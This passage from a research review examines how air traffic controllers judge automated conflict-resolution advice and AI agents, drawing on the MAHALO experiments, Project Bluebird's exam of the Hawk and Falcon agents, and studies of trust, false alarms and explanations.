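Westin and colleagues attribute the mixed results to controllers judging the optimised advice by how close its target CPA was to the margin they usually left. To test this, the researchers calculated each controller's average separation in the hand-solved conflicts and split each national group in half by how far that average was from the advised distance.

The difference was clearest in Italian scenario B with the fullest display. Controllers whose habits were close to the advised 7.7 miles left it alone (a median change of zero), while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In Swedish scenario B, also with the fullest display, both halves reduced the advised 10.5 miles. The half whose habits were closer to the advice reduced it by about 1 mile, and the other half reduced it by 3.24 miles, which would bring them to roughly 7.3 miles.

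The Swedish controllers were removing distance that the separation minimum didn't require. All the optimised advisories aimed well above the 5-mile minimum, so they needed no changes to solve the conflict. But 10.5 miles takes a bigger turn and usually a longer route, and controllers seem to have had a view about how much separation justified these.

The pattern is probably real. Seven measures, four scenarios and three displays allow 84 comparisons between the two halves, which have only seven or nine people each. About four comparisons would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Westin and colleagues list eleven that did, and in ten of them, the controllers whose habits were closer to the advice responded better. This is only a rough check because the measures overlap.

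The dividing lines between close and far are less convincing. In Italian scenario B, a controller who differed from the advice by 1.1 miles could count as far from it, while in Swedish scenario B one who differed by 2.6 miles counted as close. The researchers also didn't assign people to their habits at random, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. The advice in the two countries differed in margin, timing and size of turn. A cleaner experiment would give the same controller the same turn at the same moment and change only the margin.

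Margins also have difficulty explaining the result in Italian scenario A, where the optimised advice did best. Nine controllers there usually left a distance that differed from the advised 6.6 miles by more than 2.5 miles. Hardly any professional averages less than 4.1 miles when the minimum is 5, so these nine must usually have left more than 9.1. If they had all restored their usual distance and the other nine had changed nothing, the average change would have been at least 1.25 miles, but it was only 0.54.

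Many experienced controllers let through a tighter solution than they would normally have chosen. This is MAHALO's best evidence for outcome-based acceptance. The advice came early and needed only a small turn, which may have made up for the thinner margin. Some controllers may also not have noticed how tight it was. They couldn't reject the advice, and no real aircraft were involved.

### Why showing more could lower acceptance

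The fuller displays didn't raise acceptance overall. No measure showed a significant general effect of transparency, and the trend was slightly negative.

Westin and colleagues think the reason is that the extra information made the advised margin easier to see. A line on a radar screen shows where an aircraft will go, but the controller has to work out how close it will pass to the other one. When the display gives that distance as text, she can compare it with the distance she prefers. As the display showed more information, controllers whose habits were close to the advice responded the same or more favourably, while those with different habits generally responded less favourably. Swedish scenario B was an exception.

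In Italian scenario A, the controllers whose habits were further from the advised 6.6 miles agreed with it more than the others did when they saw only the line (p = .031). With the fullest display, they agreed with it less than the others did, although that difference wasn't significant (p = .094). This fits the idea that some of them had approved of the advice without realising how little space it left, but a reversal between two small groups is weak evidence.

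Suppose two controllers get the same advice, a 15-degree turn that will leave 6.5 miles between two aircraft. One controller normally leaves 7 miles and the other 10. If they see only the heading, both may accept it. If the display also gives the distance, the first still accepts, and the second increases the turn to about 23 degrees, which leaves 10 miles if the aircraft start 50 miles apart. Only one controller now accepts the advice unchanged, instead of two, but both know their margin and are content with it.

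CORDIS argues more broadly that transparency should help people accept good advice and refuse bad advice, so it may raise or lower the total amount of advice they accept. In its thought experiment, a display reveals the bad reasoning of automation that works badly. Controllers should then accept less of the automation's advice, and this would not mean that the display had failed.

The experiment didn't test that, because none of the advice aimed for less than the minimum and there were no dangerous errors to catch. The researchers could see that people responded differently with more information, but not whether their decisions improved. In the example, the second controller's nudge adds distance. That is probably worthwhile if her 10-mile habit protects against wind and late pilots, but if it is only a habit, the fuller display has helped her turn down a more efficient solution.

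The text also gave the software's target distance without explaining why 6.6 miles might be better than the controller's own 9 or 10. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems should provide contrastive explanations, which are reasons why a proposal is better than the operator's preferred solution.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude instead that matching advice with little explanation gave the greatest benefit. In their terms, "confusing" automation did better than "perfect" automation. They infer that transparency isn't needed as long as the system does the right thing. That may be true when the controller can see at a glance that the advice matches her own choice. But the rule is risky for designers, because the display has to be in place before anyone knows whether the next advisory will be right.

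They also state that controllers in time-critical situations generally prefer any workable solution and may not want to spend effort on understanding it. This is close to outcome-based acceptance and fits the higher acceptance in complex traffic in Ireland, but MAHALO didn't vary time pressure. Stefano Bonelli, the project's coordinator, is more cautious in CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*. He says controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it.

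### The same two conflicts, nine times each

The controllers met each of the two conflicts nine times in the main experiment, after solving it six times by hand some weeks earlier. By the fifth or sixth encounter, they may well have known what they wanted to do before the advice appeared. The researchers varied the order of the runs, which stops this learning from favouring one type of advice but doesn't remove its effect. Controllers could react quite differently when they first see unfamiliar advice on an unfamiliar conflict.

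Using only two conflicts also makes the results hard to generalise. The same Swedish controllers disliked the group advice in scenario A but liked it about as much as the personal advice in scenario B. Cocchioni and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their guidelines that advice based on a group's preferences brings no added benefit. The researchers had only three hours with each controller, which left no time to test a third conflict that might have supported or contradicted this conclusion.

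Each advisory gave one instruction to one aircraft, so the advice could not match the way some controllers work. CORDIS points out that some prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. Seeing single turns may also lead controllers to think in those terms, so advice meant to follow their preferences could end up shaping those preferences.

### More data from fewer controllers

Guleria, Tran and colleagues in Singapore had already shown how much data a learned personal model requires. For *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, they recorded 612 solved conflicts from one controller and 571 from another, about sixteen times as many per person as in MAHALO. Their models predicted which aircraft each controller would turn, with accuracies of 95.1% and 93.7%.

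The first controller turned the aircraft that was further from the crossing point in 432 of the 612 conflicts, and consistently sent it behind the other. The second turned the nearer aircraft 323 times and the further one 248 times. This split makes the second controller look undecided, yet the model could predict his or her choices almost as well as the first controller's. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore be a response to traffic details that a simple rule leaves out. However, all the conflicts came from five crossing points in one sector, and the models only had to deal with turns, so they could be much less accurate elsewhere.

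Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, extended the work to eight controllers and built both personal and group models. When professional controllers evaluated the results, they selected solutions that matched their own strategies in over 70% of scenarios. This supports the Irish finding with advice that a machine had actually learned, although the controllers chose other solutions in the remaining scenarios.

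*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes weak evidence that experience affects whether controllers accept advice. In a comparison of two controllers, the highly consistent one accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own. The second, who had less radar experience, sometimes accepted the first one's solution because it seemed more efficient. This conflicts with the Swedish MUFASA results, where the experienced controllers accepted almost everything, but both findings come from too few people to be conclusive.

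The survey also covers a 2024 experiment that tried a compromise. The software generated several solutions between the controller's usual one and the one with the shortest travel time, and gave each a score for conformance and a score for efficiency. It then combined them with an adjustable weight, which in its simplest form would be:

total score = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

The value of w ranges from 0, where the adviser ignores the controller, to 1, where it copies her. Controllers liked the matching advice best, the compromise nearly as much and the purely efficient advice least. If this result holds up, a system could gain some efficiency for a small loss of acceptance, and w could be lowered gradually as trust grows, the plan Westin and colleagues had proposed after MUFASA.

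The survey concludes that personalisation tends to increase acceptance, but warns that a system built for high acceptance may be too persuasive when it is wrong. It also notes that most of these methods produce a fixed solution, although a conflict changes while the controller is thinking about it.

### Letting controllers set the margin

MAHALO's researchers came to favour a simpler approach than modelling each controller in full. The system would look for the best solution, and the controller would adjust a few settings within safe limits. They regard the separation margin as the most promising setting to adjust. A controller who likes 8 miles would set 8, and the software would find an efficient way to provide it. This needs far less data than a personal model. It also makes the preference visible, so a supervisor could question a setting of 5.1 miles in a way that nobody can question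 a neural network's model of someone's style.

One setting won't capture everything controllers expect, though. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists other expectations, including standard traffic flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. Optimisers often produce routes that satisfy all the formal constraints but look erratic and are awkward to put into standard radio phrases. Such preferences remain extremely hard to write into a scoring formula.

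European researchers have begun to compare learned advice with advice from rules. In JARVIS, another SESAR project, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked with conflict detection alone, with advice from a system trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. The French civil aviation school ENAC hosted the trial, which had its first real-time session in March 2025 (ENAC, 2025). In Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, SESAR said it was too early to give results.

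Controllers could also describe their preferences in words. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to filter and rank a solver's proposals by rules written in ordinary language. The model succeeded in most of the tests, which used made-up rules and solutions and involved no controllers. The method depends on people knowing what they prefer, and the Swedish controllers' answers in MUFASA gave some reason to doubt that they do.

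## AI agents that kept aircraft apart and were still marked unsatisfactory on safety

The controllers in MUFASA and MAHALO judged single pieces of advice, all of which would have solved the conflict. In Britain, instructors have judged software on something closer to the whole job. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, builds AI agents that control all the traffic in a simulated sector. On its project page, *Project Bluebird*, NATS says it hopes such agents could one day help and perhaps advise controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two of the agents through an exam for trainee controllers.

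### An exam for trainees, adapted for software

NATS's basic course lasts five months. Trainees attend classes, practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and then take exam exercises they haven't seen before. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course software could take. They kept four areas:

- safety
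- controlling, which means handling aircraft well through turns, climbs and descents
- planning
- coordination, which means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height

They left out radio communication and "human factors", such as recovering from a mistake. The agents could practise on the ordinary exercises but not on the exam exercises.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam runs. An instructor watched each run, graded each area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. Candidates seldom fail for a small, isolated error but may fail for a pattern of errors.

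The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments on its practice runs, and training materials. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below cruising height. The second agent, Falcon, describes each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights. It repeatedly varies these to search for the most efficient routes that are safe and bring every aircraft to its agreed exit.

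Both agents took the exam in January 2025, but only Hawk took it again in August.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

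Falcon did well on coordination because its search treated the agreed exit as a requirement. In January, three aircraft under Hawk missed their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The researchers then changed Hawk's rules to give exit heights more priority and detect conflicts earlier. In August every aircraft reached its agreed height, and the assessor noted that "forward planning was taking place".

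That comment is a little odd, because *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) says that Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. But the assessor could see only what Hawk did, and by August it was acting as a controller with a plan would.

Richard Cannon, who leads this research at NATS, blamed a lack of processing power for one agent's failure in the first round. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with the air navigation industry's trade body, CANSO, he said the researchers had limited how far ahead that agent could plan so that it could keep up in real time, though he considered its method sound. This may explain poor planning, but Hawk got the same safety verdict even after the researchers changed its rules and it improved.

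Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after the second round. It had passed three of the four areas, but the fourth is the core of the job, and neither agent reliably provided what the assessor wanted there.

### Separation that holds if nobody says anything more

Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. The assessor acknowledged this but objected that there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk also kept all aircraft apart, but the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, which Hawk later tried to correct with new headings.

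A controller has ensured separation when the aircraft will stay apart without further instructions, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. Trainees learn this fail-safe approach from the start, and it is a much stricter standard than having no losses of separation.

Suppose two aircraft are 50 miles apart, each flying 8 miles a minute, on tracks that cross at a right angle, and will reach the crossing point at the same time. One is level at 30,000 feet. The other is at 36,000 feet and needs to descend to 26,000. They are closing at 11.3 miles a minute, so they come within 5 miles of each other after (50 − 5) / 11.3, or 4.0 minutes, and are more than 5 miles apart again after 4.9 minutes. Between those times they need 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

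The controller can clear the second aircraft straight down to 26,000 feet, or she can stop it at 31,000 feet until the first has passed. The table shows the second aircraft's height after 4.0 minutes.

| Rate of descent | Cleared straight to 26,000 feet | Cleared to 31,000 feet first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet a minute | 28,000 feet: 2,000 below the other aircraft | 31,000 feet: 1,000 above |
| 1,500 feet a minute | 30,000 feet: same height | 31,000 feet: 1,000 above |

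At 2,000 feet a minute, both instructions work, so they would score equally on a count of losses of separation. But the first works only because the aircraft happened to descend fast enough. If it descended at between 1,250 and 1,750 feet a minute, the two aircraft would lose separation. The second instruction works at any rate of descent, but it requires about two and a half minutes of level flight.

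A shortfall of 500 feet a minute is nothing unusual. Pepper and colleagues tested how well their simulator predicted a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, and that of a standard industry model was 1,009. (Descents are the hardest part of a flight to predict, so the errors may be smaller in a climb.)

A good controller might rescue the first plan. After three minutes, the slow aircraft would be at 31,500 feet, and she could still tell the pilot to stop at 31,000. But she would have to notice the problem in time, find a gap on the radio and get a quick response. An instruction that doesn't ensure separation leaves somebody to ensure it later. If the controller merely accepted the instruction from software, she might not know that this was now her responsibility.

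### Judging results that haven't happened yet

Completing an exam without losing separation is weak evidence that an agent's method is safe. Suppose descents like the first one, cleared straight through another aircraft's height, work 95% of the time. An agent that used six of them in an exam would finish without losing separation about three times in four (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If it used 20 a day in a real sector, it would lose separation about once a day. An assessor who looks at how the agent kept aircraft apart can spot this problem before it causes a loss of separation.

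This counts against the simplest version of outcome-based acceptance, in which an expert accepts any solution that kept the aircraft apart. The assessor knew that both agents had done this and still marked them down. But the assessor's reason also concerned outcomes, namely what would happen if there were a slow descent, a strong wind or a missed radio call. If "solves the problem" means working in all the conditions an operator might reasonably meet, many of these agents' solutions didn't solve the problem, and experts who care only about results should have rejected them.

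The two versions predict different behaviour when a controller sees advice that is safe but unfamiliar. A controller who cares about a range of possible outcomes may take longer to accept it, because she has to work out what would happen if things went wrong, which she already knows for her usual solution. This might explain some of the resistance to other people's solutions in the Irish experiment, but the experiment can't confirm it because the researchers had promised the controllers that every advisory would work.

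The exam shows what experts consider good advice, which may differ from what they would accept while handling traffic. Instructors are paid to find faults, and they had half an hour to watch for them with no traffic of their own. A busy controller with 15 seconds to answer an advisory might well accept the straight descent.

### Whether the instructors agreed

To check whether grades merely reflected an individual instructor's taste, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

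These are not really two separate pieces of evidence. When m people rank the same things without ties, the two measures are linked:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average rho) / m

With seven instructors, an average rho of 0.59 gives a W of 0.65, almost exactly what the researchers found. Both figures show moderate agreement. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, agreement was clearly lower, so the instructors' agreement wasn't due to chance. But with a rho of 0.59, an agent could still get a somewhat better or worse grade from a different instructor. This is one reason to have an assessor read three written reports instead of adding up marks.

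The instructors were about as consistent when they graded machines as when they graded trainees, which suggests they had a shared idea of how to mark software that solves problems in a strange way. Their consistency doesn't rule out source bias, because they would agree just as well if every instructor took a grade off for anything that looked like a machine. To test for that, researchers could show instructors the same run twice, labelled once as a trainee's and once as an agent's, much as the Swedish controllers saw the same advice under two labels.

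### Is unfamiliar the same as unsound?

A more basic objection is that the instructors all teach the same techniques, so they might agree that a solution is poor because none of them has seen it before.

The grades for controlling partly support this objection. Both agents failed that area in January, but Hawk got higher marks in the individual runs. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's solutions coming partly from experts, which made them familiar to instructors. Falcon looked for the most efficient path and was less likely to produce the orderly, repeatable patterns that the course teaches. Instructors both helped to shape Hawk and marked it. An agent that found a better way to handle traffic than the course teaches might have scored no higher than Falcon.

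There is still a practical case for agents using familiar techniques. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. Controllers who knew a colleague's style well used more unspoken agreements and shortcuts, some of which got aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel. They were more cautious and formal with colleagues they knew less well. An agent whose routes puzzle the people working with it could therefore lose some of the efficiency it gains, at least until they get used to it.

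The objection is much weaker against the safety verdicts, because a computer can check whether separation is ensured without any measure of style. Bluebird's researchers have started to do this with a newer agent, Mallard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes how Mallard is designed to simulate every plan before using it, with different winds, with pilots who respond slowly, and with 15 minutes in which no aircraft gets further instructions. If two aircraft would come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard looks for another plan.

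The layout of the airspace also helps Mallard keep aircraft apart. Mallard moves aircraft between parallel lanes 7 miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane's centre line. Aircraft in neighbouring lanes are then at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles apart, regardless of their speed or whether the radio works. Many controllers would find this an unusual way to solve a conflict because they are used to giving headings, but it meets the standard that Hawk and Falcon missed.

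The same kind of check could distinguish between the two explanations for Falcon's low marks. Researchers could run its unfamiliar solutions and the taught ones many times with random winds and descent rates, stopping all instructions partway through. If Falcon's solutions kept aircraft apart as often as the taught ones, instructors would have been marking style rather than safety. Pepper and colleagues' simulator runs one sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a thousand half-hour runs would take around ten hours.

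### Plans for live traffic in 2026

The project planned to go beyond exams in 2026. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that an agent would receive live data about real flights and give instructions to simulated copies of them. The researchers would then compare its work with that of the controllers handling the real aircraft. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

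No results from the live trial or grades from a third exam seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Comparing the agent with the controllers may be difficult, because once the agent gives an aircraft a different instruction from the one the real pilot received, the simulated traffic starts to diverge from the real traffic. After a while, the agent and the controllers are no longer solving the same problem.

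Project Bluebird has released a public version of its simulator, *BluebirdATC*, so outsiders can now build and test their own agents. Those agents can't take the original exam, which NATS keeps private. Carvell and colleagues planned to publish an equivalent set of exercises, so that other researchers could test whether an agent designed without instructors' involvement can satisfy instructors on safety.

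## What controllers asked when they watched the agents work

Instructors gave the exam grades after watching an agent for half an hour, but a controller who gets proposals from an agent has to judge each one while the aircraft are still moving. Procter and colleagues report on sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and said aloud what they thought of the agents' work.

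After talking to controllers, the researchers had decided to display each agent's plan and the "relevant aircraft", the other flights that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with the aircraft it is handling. Coloured circles marked the relevant aircraft, magenta lines showed the plan, and a scrolling list in the corner showed the latest instructions.

Hawk, which follows rules, marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, marks the aircraft that get in the way of its preferred route, then the aircraft that get in the way of those, and plans routes for the whole group together. It can therefore mark an aircraft that never comes near the selected one. Controllers found Hawk easier to follow. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but there was "a lot to interpret".

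### A slow catch-up, a needless heading and a late plan

Controllers disputed one of Hawk's circles. Hawk had treated a flight they called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. But the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and they concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

When one aircraft is 12 knots faster than the one ahead, the gap between them shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. If they start 10 miles apart, they would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. In that time, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 200 miles and would leave many sectors. If the difference were 60 knots, they would reach the minimum in five minutes. They would also reach it in five minutes with a 12-knot difference if they started 6 miles apart. Procter and colleagues don't give the gap, so it's hard to check whether the controllers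 were right.

The controllers knew that a small speed difference matters little over the time an aircraft spends in a sector, so the circle let them see that Hawk's mistake was in what it counted as a risk, before it chose an instruction. If they had seen only Hawk's instructions, they might have thought it was bad at choosing turns or heights. A designer could fix the mistake by having Hawk ignore catch-ups that would take longer than, say, 15 minutes.

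Hawk's handling of flight AKK8 puzzled them more. Hawk was still giving the flight headings when they thought it could have returned to its planned route. They couldn't understand "why it's still being vectored" and called this over-controlling.

Here the controllers relied on knowing how a controller normally finishes a manoeuvre. A controller gives an aircraft a heading off its route for a reason, and a competent one ends it once that reason has gone. An aircraft flying 15 degrees off its route at 480 knots gets about 2 miles further from it every minute until someone instructs it to return.

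The display helped the controllers notice this problem, but didn't help them explain it. They could look for a circled aircraft that justified the heading, and check the list for an instruction that ended the heading. But Hawk decides only its next instruction, so it had no plan to display. Hawk might have overestimated a risk, as with TomJet, or it might have lacked a rule for ending the heading at that point.

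*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on Project Bluebird's simulator, describes a kind of explanation that might have settled the matter. Such an explanation identifies the aircraft that caused an instruction and a change that would have made the instruction unnecessary. For example, the agent turned aircraft A right because of aircraft B, and would have left A alone if B had been 1,000 feet higher. For AKK8, this would have identified the other aircraft or shown that there wasn't one.

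Another complaint was about timing. A controller became "a lot more negative" when an agent failed to carry out an early plan for a pair of aircraft, and described an "increasing amount of negativity" towards it when it did the same thing again. To recognise the fault, the controller had to know how early a good plan should start and remember what had happened the first time. The plan lines and the list of instructions make that comparison easier because they show when the agent acted as well as whether the aircraft stayed apart.

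None of these complaints was about a loss of separation. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust a transparent and safe agent if it falls short of their standards of good controlling. As in the exam, though, those standards are partly about results, because an unnecessary heading instruction adds distance and radio calls, and a late plan leaves less room for error.

The findings are preliminary, and the paper gives neither the number of controllers nor the frequency of such remarks. The controllers only watched, so there are no acceptance rates, and people asked to comment on someone else's work tend to criticize it. Procter and colleagues also report no comparison with a plain display, so it is unclear how much the circles and lines improved the controllers' diagnoses. Procter and colleagues could have checked those diagnoses against Hawk's written rules, but they don't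 report doing so.

### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Controllers already work with tools that make mistakes. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report on visits to two British operations rooms and to simulator training sessions. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors.

They found that controllers' trust in a tool has "contours", meaning that it varies with the situation. A controller relies on the tool in some situations, checks it in others, and adjusts the boundary between the two as she gains experience.

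One controller said a tool was right about 90% of the time, but some situations called for caution because "I've been caught out here before". Another described a tool that showed a great many possible conflicts whenever the controller wanted to climb an aircraft. At least half were not real conflicts, and controllers had to get good at ruling them out.

A made-up example shows how this knowledge helps. A tool gives 100 warnings, and half are false. Sixty concern climbing aircraft, and 48 of those are false. The other 40 concern aircraft in level flight, and only two of those are false. A controller who knows only the overall figure has to check all 100. A controller who knows the pattern can check the 60 and act on the other 40, and she will respond unnecessarily to only two. Her trust has what Lee and See call specificity.

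Controllers went through this process with conflict alert, long-established software that warns when aircraft are about to come too close. In an article that Stuff republished from *The Conversation*, Procter quotes a controller who remembered that everyone was nervous when it arrived. They grew more confident as they found that its predictions were right "98% of the time, or whatever they are" and learned the few situations in which it was wrong. The number was plainly a guess, but knowing when the software would be wrong was part of what made it trustworthy.

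Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers check a tool when in doubt. The controllers draw on awkward cases that they or their colleagues have met, their understanding of how the tool works, and what other tools show. For example, a controller who knows that conflict detection works from the instructions already issued can see why it doesn't account for a climb she has planned but not yet ordered. Controllers are also taught never to rely on tools alone.

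Colleagues are especially useful for learning about rare faults. British controllers work in regular groups of about 15, known as watches. If each controller meets a particular fault once every three months, the watch as a whole meets it about five times a month, and everyone can learn from those cases if people talk about them. Watches use the same tools in different ways, so they may not all learn the same exceptions.

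Controllers may find the limits of an AI agent harder to learn than those of conflict alert, which makes one kind of prediction. An agent can turn, climb or slow any aircraft in the sector, and its designers may keep changing it. Anything a controller had learned about Hawk's exit heights in January 2025 would have been out of date by August.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Interviews can overstate how successful this learning is, so it helps to look at what controllers do. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009).

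Wickens and colleagues found no tendency for controllers at the facilities with the most false alarms to ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly. We would expect one or the other if false alarms destroyed trust in general. Controllers may have learned to tell true alerts from false ones. They may also have barely needed the alerts, because they had often responded before the alert appeared. With only five facilities, a modest effect would also be easy to miss.

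Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 false. In 258 cases, the alert didn't involve two real aircraft. The software had combined radar and satellite-based positions badly, so it reacted to an aircraft and its own duplicate or to two false positions.

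Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they still analysed each alert before acknowledging it. The other seven suppressed the alerts because there were so many. More than 99% of this system's alerts were false, so the seven had judged its reliability well, but they had also given up a last warning of the two real cases. None of the alerts led to an incident, possibly because controllers had other, more reliable warnings.

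The other 19 kept the warning but had to spend time on it. Nineteen controllers, not necessarily the same ones, said the false alarms increased their workload. Operators benefit much more from knowing when a tool is wrong than from knowing only that it is often wrong.

### Short answers at the right moment

Good explanations could help controllers learn a tool's limits faster, but controllers have little time to read them. For their paper *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants were three student controllers, two engineering students and eight instructors, each of whom had more than 15 years' experience as a controller.

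They discussed CODA, a prototype assistant that can take over routine tasks when controllers are busy. One such task is changing an aircraft's transponder code, which identifies it on radar. In one mode CODA asks for approval first, and in another it goes ahead unless the controller objects.

The controllers wanted just enough explanation to check a transfer of work quickly. They didn't ask for longer or more frequent explanations. Veyrié and colleagues turned the controllers' comments into five questions that an explanation should answer. The answers in the table are invented examples to show how short they could be.

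| Controller's question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | CODA is about to take over a task |
| Which flight or task? | Code change, flight 123 |
| Why now? | Heavy traffic expected |
| What happens next? | CODA starts in 15 seconds |
| What can I do? | Refuse, or take the task back |

The prototype shows a brief notice automatically and gives fuller reasons in a panel when the controller asks for them. The researchers had planned to give controllers five seconds to object. Controllers called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it, and to have five or six minutes' notice of changes in its level of automation.

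One comment was "You don't want to lose time by checking." The time needed for checking limits how far controllers can use the methods they apply to their present tools. If they have to compare every proposal with two other displays, they may as well do the task themselves.

The specific times came from the last workshop, which had only two controllers. CODA also doesn't resolve conflicts, and justifying taking over a code change in three words is easier than explaining why one aircraft turned and another didn't. The controllers watching AKK8 would have needed to know whether Hawk was waiting for something and, if so, what.

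For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imagined AI system that advised turning one aircraft and changing another's height. Seven saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice, and the eighth wanted one available on request. When they disagreed, only half wanted an explanation. One proposed a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic, much as Bluebird's circles do, and another said keywords would be enough.

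The controllers were also more likely to reject than accept advice they disagreed with. That goes against outcome-based acceptance, but they had a practical reason to refuse. In the example, they were asked to imagine that turning one aircraft would be enough, so the AI's solution required an instruction they thought unnecessary.

Controllers may not prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) showed 11 experienced controllers and 10 students conflict solutions with and without a heat map of safe and unsafe alternative routes. In interviews, the experienced controllers favoured the plain version and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen. Yet across both groups, the heat map increased people's stated willingness to use the tool (p = .048) and reduced their workload as estimated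 from brain activity (p = .034). The evidence for both effects is modest, and the analysis used only one scenario per display. Still, designers should probably test a brief explanation against a fuller one before relying on experts' preferences.

### Losing trust or learning the tool

A controller who asks "why did it do that?" may be losing trust in a tool or just learning its limits. Fennedy and colleagues' interviews offer one way to tell the difference. Five of the eight controllers saw no use for an explanation when they doubted the AI, and one said that distrust would make any explanation hard to believe. But six wanted an explanation when the AI gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike. One of them said, "I don't see any difference, but the AI sees something different".

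This suggests that people who have lost trust in a tool may stop asking about it. A controller who asks a question may still think the answer is worth having. She may also be questioning her own judgement, since some controllers wanted to check whether they had missed something. Cartocci and colleagues found that advice that didn't match their own solution sometimes made controllers, particularly students, doubt themselves.

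The reactions to TomJet and AKK8 fit the second reading fairly well. In both cases the controllers identified a particular weakness they could watch for next time: Hawk gives too much weight to slow catch-ups and may keep an aircraft on a heading for too long. The growing negativity is harder to classify because it began with one kind of fault, late plans for pairs of aircraft, but the controller directed it at the agent as a whole.

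A controller who has learned a limit of the agent will check its plans for converging pairs more carefully and treat its other proposals as before, whereas one who has lost trust will start rejecting or double-checking everything. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording whether controllers accept the agent's proposals in each kind of situation, before and after a fault. The think-aloud sessions couldn't do this because controllers had nothing to accept. Laboratory experiments have measured how trust falls and recovers after an aid fails, but a single overall trust score would not show whether a controller had learned a limit or lost trust in general.

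Learning is the better explanation for most of what controllers said, partly because the control-room studies show them learning about the tools they use every day in the same way. But that learning may not continue. If a controller keeps asking why aircraft stay on headings and never gets an answer, she can learn that the agent does this but not when to expect it. She then has to check every heading, and can reasonably become frustrated with the whole agent.

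The controller's role also affects how much an unanswered question matters. Procter and Rouncefield describe two possible arrangements. If the agent only recommends instructions, a controller can ignore a puzzling one and solve the problem her own way. If the agent runs the sector and she supervises, she has to decide whether to intervene before its action causes trouble.

Supervising could also weaken the knowledge she needs for that decision. Controllers recognised the faults with TomJet and AKK8 because they knew from their own work how fast a gap closes and when to end a heading. British controllers must handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that continued hands-on work and rotation between roles could help supervisors keep their skills.

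## Ship's officers deciding on a proposed avoidance manoeuvre

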